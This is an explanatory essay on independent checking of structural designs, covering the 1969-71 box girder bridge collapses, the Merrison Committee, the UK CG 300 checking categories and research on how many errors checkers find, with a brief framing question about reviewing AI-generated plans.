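# What independent design checking in structural engineering shows about verifying AI-generated plans

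## What is an independent design check, and why do engineers require one?

In an independent design check, engineers who took no part in producing a structural design verify it using their own models and calculations. The designer is the person or firm that produces the design and is responsible for it, and the checker is the person or team that verifies it. In the United States, the individual responsible for the design is called the engineer of record, and an independent check by an outside firm is usually called peer review. British road authorities began requiring independent checks for major bridges in the 1970s, after a series of collapses had killed more than fifty people. Several other countries have since adopted the British procedures.

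### From load to drawing

The calculation for a single floor beam includes most of what a checker looks for. Suppose a steel beam spans six metres between two columns and supports a strip of floor four metres wide. The floor, with the people and furniture on it, weighs 5 kilonewtons per square metre (a kilonewton is roughly the weight of 100 kilograms), so each metre of beam carries 20 kilonewtons. The load reaches the ground along what engineers call the load path, which runs from the floor into the beam, along the beam to the bolts at its ends, down the columns and into the foundations. If any part of the path is too weak, its failure can bring down the rest.

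Next, the designer calculates the forces that the load creates inside the beam. If the beam rests freely on its supports, the bending moment (the bending effect) at mid-span is *wL*²/8, where *w* is the load per metre and *L* is the span. For this beam, that is 20 × 6² ÷ 8, or 90 kilonewton-metres. Each end also passes half the total load, 60 kilonewtons, to its column. These figures are the demand, the force a part must carry, while capacity is the force it can carry. Bending capacity is the strength of the steel multiplied by a number that describes the shape of the section. A common beam about 300 millimetres deep has a capacity of 165 kilonewton-metres, which is about 1.8 times the demand. If the rules require a ratio of at least 1.7, called the safety factor, the beam passes. Modern codes use separate factors for loads and materials, with much the same effect. Then somebody draws the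 beam and its bolts, and the fabricator makes what the drawing shows.

An error can enter at any of these steps. The load may be wrong. If the owner fills the room with archive shelving at twice the assumed weight, the demand rises to 180 and exceeds the capacity. The model, which is the simplified version of the structure that the designer analyses, may also be wrong. A beam whose ends cannot rotate has to resist only *wL*²/12, which is 60, so a designer who assumes rigid ends will provide a capacity of 1.7 × 60, or 102. If the real bolts let the ends turn, the demand is 90 and most of the margin is gone, even though the arithmetic is correct. Arithmetic slips can do more damage still. For example, a designer who forgets to square the span gets a demand of 15 instead of 90. The drawing may also be wrong even when the calculation is right, for example if it shows two bolts instead of the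 four required.

The safety factor covers ordinary variation, such as a batch of steel that is a few per cent weaker than another, an unusual crowd on a floor, or a column slightly out of line. These deviations are small and partly cancel, so a ratio of 1.7 absorbs them. Gross errors can be much larger. Forgetting to square the span can make the calculated demand wrong by a factor of six, and no client would pay for a margin of six on everything. The safety factor also applies only to demands the designer has calculated. If the designer never considered some way in which a part might fail, the margin against that failure is a matter of luck. Raising every safety factor would use a lot more steel and still leave the worst errors in the design, so someone has to find them.

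### Four ways of checking

The easiest check is for designers to review their own work. This catches slips such as a misplaced decimal point or a figure copied from the wrong row. It is poor at catching mistaken assumptions, because a designer who wrongly assumed the ends of a beam were rigid will probably assume so again.

In an overview check, an experienced engineer reviews whether the results look reasonable, without repeating the calculations. A steel floor beam is usually about a twentieth as deep as its span. The designer who forgot to square the span would have drawn a beam about half that depth, which an experienced engineer would notice. The beam with the mistaken rigid ends would be about 250 millimetres deep instead of 300, which looks only a little slim. Overview checks find errors large enough to make the design look wrong. In some countries, this is the only kind of check done.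 Firth (2007), in *Adding confidence and reducing risk*, describes checks of very substantial structures that amount to a quick glance at the calculations by someone in the designer's own office.

In a detailed check, the checker goes through the designer's calculations line by line and finds arithmetic errors, misread tables and drawings that do not match the figures. But because the checker follows the designer's reasoning, they can be persuaded by a plausible argument that is wrong. Firth describes a guyed mast, a tall pole held up by cables, whose designer used a spreadsheet containing a systematic error. An outside reviewer examined the spreadsheet to see whether the process looked correct, and it did. Every cable arrived on site exactly three metres too long, though nobody was hurt. The reviewer was independent of the designer but had relied on the designer's method. Firth thinks it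 very unlikely that a second engineer starting from a blank sheet would have made the same mistake.

In a fully independent check, the checker takes the design drawings, builds a separate model, preferably in different software, and works out the forces before comparing results with the designer's. In the floor example, a checker who saw light bolts on the drawing would model ends that can turn, obtain a demand of 90, and find a capacity of 102 where the rules require 153. Firth expects two sound analyses to differ by perhaps 10 or 15 per cent, but both engineers should reach the same verdict on whether the part is acceptable. If the gap is larger, both look for the cause. Some clients have misunderstood this and insisted that the checker use the designer's software and model, and confirm that the input data match before running the analysis. Firth observes that this tests only whether two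 people can type the same numbers into two computers.

Even a full recalculation doesn't check everything. The designer and checker work to the same design criteria, which clients commonly give the checker without asking for an opinion on them. If the criteria put the floor load at 5 kilonewtons per square metre, but the floor will hold archive shelving that exceeds this load, both engineers will use 5 and neither will discover the error. The checker also certifies only the design, not the finished structure, unless the client also pays for site supervision.

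Firth estimates that a full independent check costs less than half a per cent of the construction cost for a bridge worth more than about £10 million. Firth also states that independently checked designs very rarely cause serious trouble. This may well be true, but the paper gives no counts. Clients who pay for a thorough check probably also choose their designers more carefully, so the check may not be the only reason these designs do well.

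### The bridge failures around 1970

The modern British requirement for independent checks arose from problems with steel box girder bridges. A steel box girder is a long hollow beam made of thin plates, with ribs called stiffeners to keep the plates flat. It is light for its strength, and in the 1960s bridge designers used it for ever larger spans. They often followed old codes without reviewing them for structures of such different scale and proportions, according to *Merrison revolutionised design after 1970 UK box girder collapses* (2018). A thin plate under compression can buckle, bowing sideways and losing its strength long before the steel itself would crush. Erection is risky because a half-built bridge carries its weight differently from a finished one, and parts that will later be lightly stressed may be under heavy compression for a few weeks.

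Sean Brady's *West Gate Bridge collapse*, published by Engineers Ireland, describes four bridges that buckled between 1969 and 1971. On 6 November 1969, builders in Vienna joined the two halves of the Fourth Danube Bridge on a warm afternoon. As the evening cooled, the steel shrank and squeezed the bottom plates, and the bridge buckled in three places but stayed up. Lowering the inner supports would have prevented this, but the builders had put it off until the next day. On 2 June 1970, a 61-metre arm of the bridge at Milford Haven in Wales, projecting from its pier over the River Cleddau, buckled at the support and killed four people. West Gate Bridge in Melbourne collapsed on 15 October 1970, killing 35. On 10 November 1971, a bridge over the Rhine near Koblenz buckled halfway along its projecting arm, where lengths of stiffener met. Brady counts 13 dead at Koblenz, while Firth's *Learning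 from history* gives 12.

The Milford Haven collapse was a wrong-model error of the kind described above. A diaphragm failed, which is a plate across the inside of the box that passes the bridge's load into the pier. Engineers at the British Aircraft Corporation later simulated the collapse, and their results suggested that the load on the diaphragms could have been twice what would buckle them, according to Grace's Guide's *Milford Haven Bridge*. No normal safety factor covers an overload that large. The designers' analysis could not have predicted the failure. Engineer-it's *Structural design failures* attributes this to a model too simple to represent the buckling, at a time when a better one was difficult to run, and to a code of practice whose rules did not cover the problem. A checker who went through the designers' calculations would probably have found them correct, and an independent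 checker who relied on the same code would quite possibly have approved the design too.

The errors at West Gate, over the River Yarra, were more ordinary, and there were many more of them. Freeman, Fox & Partners, the London firm that designed the Milford Haven bridge, had also designed this one. The contractor built each span as two half-width strips, lifted them 50 metres and joined them in the air. On the western side the two strips differed in height by 115 millimetres, so the crew loaded one of them with 51 tonnes of concrete blocks to bring them level. The top plates buckled. A month later workers began removing bolts from a joint so that the plates could slide flat. According to Engineers Ireland, the remaining bolts sheared after workers had removed 37, and the span fell.

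The Royal Commission that investigated the collapse looked beyond the bolts. In the introduction to its report, which Hitchings reprints in *West Gate*, the commission put the primary blame on the designers for neglecting the structural design process and failing to check the contractor's erection proposals properly. It found that the margins of safety were inadequate during erection and would also have been inadequate in service if the bridge had been finished.

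Charrett (2009), in *Contractual lessons from construction failures*, reports that the design office had no effective system for checking its work, and that many errors of arithmetic and engineering principle went unnoticed until the Commission examined it. The contract required the designers to give the contractor their calculations, which the contractor needed to judge the stresses of erection, but they never did. They then approved the contractor's erection calculations without checking them. Early in 1970 the client, uneasy about the design, asked the designers to review their own figures, but by June they had made little progress. After Milford Haven the client asked for an independent check, which the project's consulting engineers commissioned themselves from an associated firm in London.

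Even that compromised check produced an interim report, in September 1970, which warned of probable overstress at several places, including joints between members. The designers had also found high stresses themselves and recommended adding another 160 tons of steel, which the Commission later judged vitally necessary but still not enough. But work continued during the check, and the final report arrived after the span had fallen, too late to protect the men on the bridge.

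### The Merrison Committee

Three weeks after the Melbourne collapse, the British government announced an independent technical committee on large steel box girder bridges, chaired by Alec Merrison, vice-chancellor of the University of Bristol. Its terms of reference covered design rules, methods of erection and any special matters affecting contract procedures (Hansard, 1970). The committee issued interim design rules in 1971, and engineers applied them to bridges in service and those not yet open. According to Charrett, 32 of 51 highway bridges in service in England needed strengthening, as did 28 of 37 that had not yet opened. In the meantime, the environment secretary restricted traffic on trunk road bridges, while describing the risk as very slight (Hansard, 1971).

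Individual carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the 60 deficient bridges out of 88. Their designers had presumably followed the rules of the day, and checkers who applied the same rules would have passed them. The committee therefore needed new design rules to address the ignorance about thin plates, and new procedures to address the failures of care and organisation that West Gate had exposed. Its final report of 1973 recommended that an independent engineer certify both that the permanent design was adequate and that it complied with the technical requirements. Certifying adequacy was separate from checking compliance, and obliged the checker to judge the concept of the structure as well as the stress analysis. A second independent check should cover the method of erection, by engineers other than the designer, who would have full details of the method and a right to veto it. Both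 checks had to be complete before the work they covered began. Merrison told a conference in 1973 that no code or contract could guarantee against "stupidity, carelessness or incompetence", though one could do a great deal to discourage them.

The practice soon spread from box girders to all major British bridges and to others that behaved unusually. By 2002, when the Highways Agency published *Technical Approval of Highway Structures*, it was a standing procedure. An agreed document, the Approval in Principle, recorded the design criteria, and one of four categories determined the form of the check. The stated purpose was to reduce the chance of errors that affect a structure's fitness for use and, above all, to minimise risk to the public.

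AI systems now write long and complex plans that someone else has to approve before anybody acts on them. The reviewer's position is much like a structural checker's, with the added difficulty that the AI may be more capable than the reviewer. What can reviewers learn from engineers' experience with checks that worked and checks that missed fatal errors?

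## How do the rules decide who may check a design?

CG 300, a standard formerly numbered BD 2/12, sets the rules for checking structures on motorways and trunk roads throughout the United Kingdom, and other clients may choose to use it. The more complex a structure is, the more independent of the designer the checker must be. Someone who works alongside the designer may check a small culvert, but the checker of a suspension bridge must come from a separate organisation.

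The clause numbers and limits below come from version 0.2.1 of CG 300, dated February 2025, which a newer edition had replaced by April 2026. The Standards for Highways website, which carries the road authorities' standards, lists CG 300 among 52 design documents amended to match the modernised edition of National Highways' *Manual of Contract Documents for Highway Works (MCHW)*, published on 30 September 2025. The only part of the manual listed for CG 300 concerns minor structures, such as lighting columns, so the checking rules for bridges have probably changed little.

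### From proposal to certificate

The procedure involves the designer, the checker and the technical approval authority, which acts for the owner of the road. The designer first proposes a category from 0 to 3, and the authority agrees or requires a different one. The category determines the form of the check, the certificates that follow it, and whether the design needs an Approval in Principle. Designs in categories 1, 2 and 3 need one, but the authority may waive it for categories 1 and 2 where it would add nothing.

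The Approval in Principle fixes the basis of the design before the detailed work begins. The designer uses it to describe the site, the ground and the proposed structure, set out the loads and the method of analysis, and list the standards that will apply. Anything that differs from those standards or that they do not cover, such as a new material, is called a departure, and the authority must agree to it separately.

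The checker must agree the document before it goes to the authority. This requirement is newer than the rest of the procedure, and it gives checkers a say over design criteria, which Firth found they commonly lacked. In the earlier floor example, a checker who suspected that the room would hold archive shelving could object to the assumed load before anyone had sized a beam. The requirement's value depends on how closely the checker examines the criteria. A checker can sign in a few minutes, and the fee may not cover the time needed to question the loads.

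The authority then appraises the criteria, principles and methods, along with the ground investigation, the working life of the structure, and how people will inspect, maintain and eventually demolish it. It signs when it is satisfied. Under clause 2.45, calculations are not part of the submission, and the authority will not review them even if a designer sends them.

This division of labour dates from the 1970s. After the box girder collapses, the Ministry of Transport decided to keep examining criteria and methods but not computations, and to require a certificate that someone independent had checked both the design and the computations. This makes sense partly because an authority that reworked every calculation would need a design office as large as those of the firms it supervised, and designers might come to rely on it. Clause 2.55 guards against such reliance, since under it the authority's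 agreement relieves neither the designer nor the checker of any responsibility, including responsibility for the arithmetic. Examining criteria and methods is also sensible because the trouble at Milford Haven lay in the method and the code. However, if the designer and the checker both get the numbers wrong, nobody later in the process will recalculate them.

Once all three have signed, the design and the check can begin, and they can run in parallel if the parties wish. The checker examines every aspect of the design, including whether the drawings and specifications show what the calculations require.

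Finally, the designer and the checker each provide a certificate declaring that they have used due professional skill and care. Each certificate is signed by the team leader, who must be a chartered engineer or hold an equivalent qualification, and by a senior representative of the organisation. Construction cannot start until the authority has accepted these certificates. The public cannot use the structure until the authority has accepted another certificate confirming that the builders followed the agreed documents, although an interim version can allow the road to open before the final paperwork is complete. An Approval in Principle is valid for three years, and later changes to the design need an addendum to it.

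### The tests for each category

Several of the tests refer to skew, the angle by which a bridge's crossing of an obstacle differs from a right angle. A heavily skewed deck twists under load, which makes it harder to analyse.

| Category | Main tests for bridges and retaining walls | Approval in Principle | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Single span under 5 m; wall retaining between 1.5 and 2.5 m of earth | No | Another engineer, who may be from the design team |
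| 1 | Single span from 5 m to under 20 m, with skew under 25°; wall retaining from 2.5 m to under 7 m | Yes, unless waived | Another engineer, who may be from the design team |
| 2 | Anything that does not fit the other categories | Yes, unless waived | A separate team, which may be from the same organisation |
| 3 | Any span over 50 m; skew over 45°; wall retaining 14 m or more; novel, movable, suspended or post-tensioned structures, among others | Yes | A separate organisation |

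Structures in categories 0 and 1 must also follow the standards fully. If the designer of a small bridge later asks for a departure, the authority reviews the category and will typically move the bridge up to category 2, unless the departure has little structural effect. This makes sense because the standards reflect accumulated experience. A designer who departs from them loses some of the protection of that experience, so a check by a second engineer from the same team is no longer enough.

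Category 3 covers any complex structure that needs sophisticated analysis, and any structure with at least one of fifteen listed features. Some of these features are measurable, such as a span over 50 metres. The list also includes steel decks made of thin plates stiffened by ribs, as might be expected after the events of 1970. Structures whose critical parts are hidden or hard to inspect are listed too, presumably because an error the checker misses there may go unnoticed until something breaks.

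Other features on the list must be judged rather than measured, such as whether a bridge is "unconventional, novel or esoteric" or whether its foundations pose a difficult problem. The designer judges first, and has some reason to prefer the lower category, since a check by colleagues is usually cheaper and easier to arrange than one by another firm. A designer who has misunderstood the structure may also believe that it is ordinary. The authority can correct for both problems by requiring a higher category, but only if someone there notices what the designer missed.

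The listed tests have little to do with how many people a failure would kill. Under them, an 18-metre span falls in category 1 whether it crosses a railway or a ditch. But according to a note to clause 2.21, the boundaries are not rigid, and the decision should take account of the possible consequences of failure as well as complexity and whole-life cost. So the authority may well put the railway bridge in category 2, but only by using its discretion.

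### Three bridges

A bridge with a single span of 12 metres that crosses a minor road almost squarely is too long for category 0. It belongs in category 1 if it rests simply on its supports, or is built in one piece with them, and the designer wants no departures. The designer writes an Approval in Principle, unless the authority waives it, and another engineer checks the work. That engineer may have attended the design meetings and may have the same manager as the designer. A skew of 30 degrees would put the same 12-metre bridge in category 2, and post-tensioning the concrete would put it in category 3.

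The next bridge has two 15-metre spans with a pier between them. Each span is shorter than the 20-metre limit for category 1, but that limit applies only to single-span bridges. If the ground is good and the skew modest, nothing on the category 3 list applies either, so the bridge is in category 2 by default. It would be even if each span were 30 metres. A team that took no part in the design must check it, but that team may come from the designer's own firm. This keeps engineers from reviewing their own reasoning, but the checkers may still share the designers' spreadsheet, their usual way of modelling piers, or pressure from the same director to issue the drawings quickly.

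The third bridge is a post-tensioned concrete footbridge of a form that nobody has built before. In post-tensioning, workers thread steel cables or bars through the hardened concrete and tighten them, squeezing the concrete so that it does not crack under load. Either the post-tensioning or the new form would be enough to put the bridge in category 3. The designer proposes an outside organisation as checker, and the authority agrees to it based on its relevant experience and competence. Florida's rules would place the bridge in Florida category 2 and also require an outside firm to check it.

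All four of the bridges that buckled between 1969 and 1971 would be in category 3 on span alone. But they failed during erection, so a check of the finished design would have covered only part of the danger. CG 300 classifies temporary works and erection proposals separately, by whom and what they could harm. Proposals that could affect a public road or any place open to the public are type P, and normally go into category 2 or 3. If the work can't affect the public but affects the permanent structure enough to need an independent check, the proposal is type S and takes the same category as the structure. Lifting half a box girder and bolting it to the other half in the air would be type P or type S. Type N covers works that could harm only people under the main contractor's control, and no property belonging to the client or anyone else. These works stay outside the approval procedure, and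 the contractor checks them under its own rules. For type N, the standard therefore leaves the protection of site workers, who were the people killed at West Gate, to their employer and general safety law.

### What counts as independent

Clause 2.74 contains the central rule, which requires the fully independent check described earlier. The checker's analytical models and work must be independent of the designer's, and the two may not exchange calculation sheets or anything similar. Each is responsible for the accuracy of the computer programs it uses and their suitability for the problem.

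The rule has limits, because the designer and the checker work from the same Approval in Principle, and so from the same loads, standards and description of the ground. The checker can challenge any of these, and a report calling for changes must go to the authority as well as the designer, so the designer cannot suppress it. But unless somebody raises a challenge, both sets of calculations start from the same assumptions. A note allows the two teams to use different methods of analysis but does not require it, and the clauses on checking do not stop both teams from running the same commercial program with the same default settings.

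Clause 2.74.1 relaxes the separation by allowing the designer and the checker to consult each other during the work to make sure that their results are comparable.

There are good practical reasons to let the designer and checker compare notes as they work. In the floor beam example, the designer assumed rigid ends and calculated a bending moment of 60 kilonewton-metres, while the checker assumed that the ends could turn and got 90. If they talk early, they can find the difference quickly, look at the bolts and decide who is right. If they can't talk until the end, the difference may emerge only after the designer has finished the drawings, when changing them is expensive and everyone is under pressure to find a reason not to. Many differences are also harmless. For example, one engineer may have included the weight of the road surfacing in a total while the other listed it separately. Without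 some contact, checkers would fill their reports with these discrepancies, and the serious ones would be harder to spot.

The same conversation can also undermine the evidence it was meant to produce. Suppose the designer is senior, confident and wrong, and explains that the bolts are stiff enough to hold the ends rigid. The checker finds this plausible, changes the model and gets 60. Neither engineer has sent the other a calculation sheet, so they haven't broken the rule on those. The results are now comparable, and both engineers sign. Anyone who reads the certificates will believe that two separate analyses reached the same answer, when the checker's result depends on an assumption taken from the designer.

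Knowing the designer's figure can skew a check even when nobody is persuaded of anything. A checker who gets a different figure will look for mistakes, very likely starting with their own model, but one who gets the same figure has no reason to look. Checkers therefore tend to find errors that push the two results apart and miss errors that happen to bring them together. They may also correct one real mistake, see that the figures are now within 10 per cent of each other, and stop with another mistake still in the model.

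The authority would see little of this. It hears about disagreements that the two parties cannot resolve, and about changes that the checker thinks the design or the agreed criteria need. A checker who changes their own model after a telephone call does not have to report it. As a simple precaution, the checker could record a first set of results before seeing the designer's, and both could then log every change they made after comparing results and the reason for it. This would keep most of the benefit of talking. The clauses on checking do not require it, but a careful firm can do it anyway.

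If the two reach a deadlock, the dispute goes to the authority at once under clause 2.73, and the authority has to settle it. This is awkward because the authority does not review calculations. It can call the two together before accepting their certificates, and in practice it presumably asks each side to explain its assumptions. That may be a better way to find the cause of a disagreement than a third set of calculations.

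The standard covers commercial independence only briefly. For category 3 the checker must be a separate organisation, but the designer proposes it. The authority's stated grounds for agreeing are experience and competence, and clause 2.67 does not define how separate the organisation must be. West Gate's independent check went to a firm associated with the project's own consulting engineers, and an authority today would have to use its own judgement to refuse such an arrangement. The contract determines who pays the checker, and when a contractor both designs and builds, it often pays both the designer and the checker. The checker may then hope for more work from the people whose design they are checking. Most engineers would resist this pressure, and their signatures put their reputations at stake, but the procedure relies on them to resist it.

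### How other systems choose the checker

The Eurocodes, European structural design standards that Britain also uses, describe three levels of design checking. The lowest level lets the people who prepared the design check it themselves. The middle level requires different people, following their organisation's procedures, and the highest requires a different organisation. These levels resemble the British categories, except that CG 300 never accepts self-checking, even for a 4-metre culvert.

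The larger difference is in how a structure gets its level. The Eurocode levels depend mainly on the consequences of failure, so a farm building that people rarely enter gets the lowest level and a grandstand or concert hall gets the highest. A crowded hall with a simple structure could therefore need an outside checker, while a barn with an unusual and difficult structure might not. The British highway tests would do the reverse, unless the authority stepped in. Each approach misses something, because errors are more likely in difficult structures and do more harm in crowded ones. The Eurocode levels are guidance that countries may adopt or adapt, and they leave the appointment and payment of the checker to national rules and contracts.

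Germany has gone furthest in separating the checker from the designer. Its federal states license experienced structural engineers as checking engineers (*Prüfingenieure*), who examine the structural calculations and drawings for buildings above a certain size or difficulty. They read the designer's calculations, which a British category 3 checker must not do, and usually run their own comparison calculations for the important parts. They also visit the site during construction to check whether the builders have followed the drawings.

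In the traditional German arrangement, the building authority selects the checking engineer, who acts on its behalf. The owner pays, but the fee follows a public scale based on the value and difficulty of the structure. The designer has no say in the choice, and nobody can win the job by offering a cheaper and quicker check. Some states now let the owner appoint a licensed checker directly. The state still controls who holds a licence, but the owner can favour checkers who have caused little trouble before.

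Buildings in England have no equivalent of the four highway categories. A building control body reviews whether the plans comply with the building regulations, and it examines the structural calculations in more or less depth depending on the project and the staff available. For most buildings, the developer may choose either the local council or a private approver, and pays the fee in both cases. A building gets a fully independent structural check only if the client, an insurer or the designer's own firm wants one.

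After the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017, Judith Hackitt reviewed the building regulations and objected that developers could pick their own regulator. The Building Safety Act 2022 ended that practice for blocks of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high, whose developers must now apply to a national regulator and pay its charges. British highway designers still nominate their own checkers, subject to the authority's agreement.

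## How many errors do checkers find?

Checking efficiency is the share of a design's errors that a check finds, so a check with an efficiency of 0.7 finds seven errors in ten. The British categories are based on the assumption that a separate organisation will find more errors than a colleague of the designer, but the rules give no figures, and researchers have seldom measured efficiency. The main experiments date from the 1980s and used short, routine calculations. Much of the later work is computer simulation based on error rates from the same period. Real projects generate plenty of records, but these mostly cover either errors that checkers found or failures that followed errors they missed, and calculating efficiency requires both.

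### Experiments with known errors

To measure efficiency, a researcher has to know how many errors there were to find. Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, collected data on three kinds of checking. For self-checking, they used undergraduates' reassessment of examination answers, where a marker can count the remaining errors. For detailed and overview checking, they surveyed practising engineers.

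An earlier report by the same researchers, *Human error in structural reliability IV* (1985), describes one of these surveys. The researchers planted several errors in a set of wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame and gave the calculations to engineers to check. Wind loads suit this kind of test because errors of the same size can have very different effects. The designer starts from a wind speed, adjusts it for terrain and height, converts it to a pressure and multiplies by factors for the shape of the building. Pressure rises with the square of speed, so a speed 20 per cent too low gives a pressure 36 per cent too low. A 20 per cent error in a minor term, such as the drag of the wind along a side wall, would hardly change the frame. The researchers therefore compared detection with both the size of the error and its effect on the design. They also recorded how detection varied with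 the time spent.

The models of checking that others had proposed were too simple to fit these results. The 1989 paper proposed new ones for each kind of check, which accounted for the size of the error, the time available and the checker's experience.

A single fixed efficiency would not fit, because some errors are harder to find than others. In the floor beam example, an overview checker would notice that the designer had forgotten to square the span, but could easily miss the wrongly assumed rigid ends. A checker who finds half the errors on the first day will not necessarily find half of the rest on the second, because the easy ones have gone. More time also won't help an engineer find a buckling error if they have never heard of plate buckling.

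Experience helps, but method may matter more. In another experiment, engineers explored computer models that contained mistakes. Those who knew the subject noticed more of them, but how the engineers changed the inputs had a larger effect. When several inputs change at once, it is hard to predict the correct result, so a wrong one is not surprising. This suggests that a checker should change one load at a time and see whether the forces change as expected.

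The data on structural checking are limited and the results preliminary, as *Checking Models in Structural Design* acknowledges. Students rechecking an examination paper are short of time and experience, so they may be a poor guide to how designers review their own work. The engineers in the surveys probably expected to find errors and looked harder than they would in the office. But they also had no drawings to compare, no designer to telephone and no design to sign off, which would tend to make them find fewer errors. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so there is no obvious way to correct the results for a real project.

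### Errors that look reasonable

Simulation lets researchers plant far more errors than engineers could check, but the results depend on what the researchers assume about people. *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design* (Stewart, 1992) divides the design of one concrete beam into eleven steps, such as reading a value from a table or calculating a depth, and gives each step an error rate. The rate for a single addition or multiplication is 1.28 per cent, based on a survey of engineering undergraduates, and it rises in proportion to the number of operations, reaching 7.7 per cent for six. The rate for reading a design chart is 2 per cent, a figure from professional engineers. At these rates, about a quarter of the designs would contain at least one error before anyone checked them.

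The simulated designer then reconsiders any result that looks unreasonable. If repeating the last step does not help, the designer goes back several steps and, if that fails too, starts again. This reduces the average number of errors in a thousand designs from 285 to 76, but the reduction is very uneven.

| Kind of step | Errors per 1,000 designs before self-correction | After | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
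| Calculations | 205 | 27 | 87% |
| Reading a chart | 18 | 2 | 88% |
| Reading a value from a table | 50 | 35 | 30% |
| Choosing bars from a table of sizes | 12 | 12 | 1% |
| All steps | 285 | 76 | 73% |

Calculation errors often produce absurd answers, for example when a decimal point is misplaced. A designer who misreads a table tends to take the value next to the right one, which looks just as sensible. So table errors make up about a fifth of the errors at the start and more than three fifths of those that remain. The next checker therefore has to find errors that have already been missed because they looked normal.

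Some of Stewart's assumptions are generous to the designer, who keeps recalculating until successive results agree, but others are harsh. For example, the designer accepts any beam depth within 50 per cent of the correct one, so a beam that should be 500 millimetres deep would pass at 300, which many engineers would query. The model also assumes that designers vary in carefulness, with one at the 90th percentile making nine times as many errors as one at the 10th, but that spread comes from estimates for operators of nuclear power plants.

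The larger limitation is that the simulation covers only slips, which are errors people make without noticing, such as a wrong sum. It leaves out mistakes, in which someone chooses the wrong approach believing it is right, such as an unsuitable combination of loads. The errors behind the Milford Haven collapse were mistakes of this kind, and repeating the calculations would not have exposed them.

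A later Dutch simulation added a second checker. *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering* (De Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri, 2014) modelled how a typical engineering firm designs a concrete beam in an office building. With no checking, 78 per cent of the designs were free of error. Self-checking raised this to 85 per cent, and a superior's review then raised it to 89 per cent. The designer therefore corrected about a third of the flawed designs, and the superior corrected about a quarter of those still flawed.

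The superior missed most of the flawed designs but caught nearly all of those with far too little steel, which were the ones likely to fail. Supervision therefore greatly reduced the simulated probability of failure. For an experienced designer, it fell from 5.2 to 1.0 in a thousand for a single beam, and from 1.1 to 0.3 in a thousand for a beam in a frame. Experience, by contrast, raised the share of error-free designs from 89 to 92 per cent but barely changed the probability of failure, because experienced designers still produced about as many seriously weak beams as inexperienced ones. De Haan and colleagues attribute the small effect of experience to the simplicity of the task.

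Both findings should be read with care because the modelled checks compare a result with what the checker considers realistic, which is bound to catch large errors and miss small ones. De Haan and colleagues say their figures are useful only for comparing one design process with another. In both simulations, about a quarter of unchecked designs contain an error, but this rough agreement is not confirmation, because De Haan and colleagues adjusted their error rates partly by reference to Stewart's work.

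The simulations show why counting the errors found can mislead. If a design has nine wrong dimensions and one missing beam, a checker who finds only the wrong dimensions has an efficiency of 0.9. A checker who finds only the missing beam has an efficiency of 0.1 but may have prevented a collapse.

### What a second check adds

If each check finds a share *e* of the errors that reach it, the share left after *k* checks is (1 − *e*)*ᵏ*. For example, if each check finds 70 per cent of the errors that reach it, two checks leave 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, of the original errors.

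| Efficiency of each check | Errors left after one check | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 49% | 34% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

The first row is close to a rule of thumb from software. Graham (2010) traced it to a 1995 paper by Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement. Jones held that each review, inspection or test removes about 30 per cent of the bugs present, so a program needs between six and twelve in succession. By the formula, six would leave 12 per cent of the bugs and twelve would leave just over 1 per cent. Software firms can run that many because they can repeat most tests with little effort. A structural engineer can't test a bridge by building it repeatedly, so a few checks have to find the errors, and each has to catch a much larger share of them.

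To find out how good a check must be, the team that ran the 1985 survey simulated the design of a steel rafter, the sloping roof beam in the kind of frame that supports a warehouse or farm shed. Checking efficiencies between 0.6 and 0.9 were the most effective in improving reliability, and two separate checks were often enough to virtually eliminate failures due to human error. By the formula, two such checks leave between 1 and 16 per cent of the errors in place, but most errors don't bring a structure down. Some make it stronger than necessary, and the safety factor absorbs many of the rest. Rafter design is about as routine as structural design gets, so we can infer little from this result about box girders with thin plates.

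The formula assumes that misses are independent, which means that an error the first checker missed is no harder for the second to find than any other. This usually makes the result too optimistic, because engineers who learned from the same textbooks and use the same software will sometimes miss the same error for the same reason.

Even two checkers with nothing in common would find fewer errors than the formula predicts if some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose half the errors in a design are easy and half are hard, and any checker finds 95 per cent of the easy ones and 45 per cent of the hard ones. The average efficiency is 0.7, as before. After two checks, almost none of the easy errors remain, but 30 per cent of the hard ones do (0.55 × 0.55). Overall, 15 per cent of the errors survive instead of the 9 per cent the formula predicts, and nearly all of them are hard. The table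 errors in Stewart's simulation followed much the same pattern. A third check of the same kind would still leave 17 per cent of the hard errors, so it may be better to spend the money on a different kind of check.

Whether another check is worth paying for depends mostly on what a failure would cost. *Optimization of Structural Design Checking* (1989) describes a decision model that weighs the cost of checking against the expected losses, for designers with and without insurance, and applies it to a steel rafter. The best strategy was a thorough self-check followed by an overview check. One independent check was also necessary if failure was likely to be catastrophic.

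An independent check with an efficiency of 0.7 pays for itself if it costs less than 0.7 times the chance that the design contains a fatal error, multiplied by the loss if the structure fails. Suppose, for illustration, that checking a shed costs £1,000 and a collapse would cost £300,000. The check is worthwhile only if more than about one shed design in 210 still contains a fatal error, which is unlikely after a careful self-check. For a grandstand, suppose that the check costs £20,000 and a collapse with many deaths would cost the equivalent of £500 million. The check is then worthwhile if more than one design in 17,500 contains such an error. The Eurocodes' stricter checking for buildings whose failure would have more serious consequences follows the same logic. However, nobody can estimate the chance of a fatal error well for a novel structure, and clients who assume that it is the same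 as for a shed will buy too little checking.

The number of errors left after a check also depends on whether designers keep correcting their own work. In Stewart's simulation, self-correction left 76 errors in a thousand designs, and an independent check that catches 70% of errors would reduce these to about 23. If designers stopped correcting their own work because someone else was going to check it, there would be 285 errors before the check and about 86 after it, so the structure would be less safe than with self-correction alone. Hanson (2020), in *How Structural Engineers Find Errors in Analysis and Design Results*, interviewed 35 structural engineers and concluded that designers should share responsibility for quality control with reviewers. Arup, in *As structural engineers, safety must be our highest priority*, considers formal checks very unlikely to catch all the mistakes in a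 building design, and puts more weight on a team with varied skills whose members keep questioning their own work.

### When competent engineers disagree

An independent check can find an error only if the checker recognises that a difference between two results is significant. Hanson's interviews produced 145 pieces of information about errors, and Hanson sorted the ways of finding errors into eight categories, including rules of thumb, drawing or displaying the results, trying extreme values, and remembering a similar project. Hanson recommends that training draw heavily on the strategies that involve comparison. A fully independent check is a large-scale comparison, and it works best when two correct analyses would give nearly the same answer.

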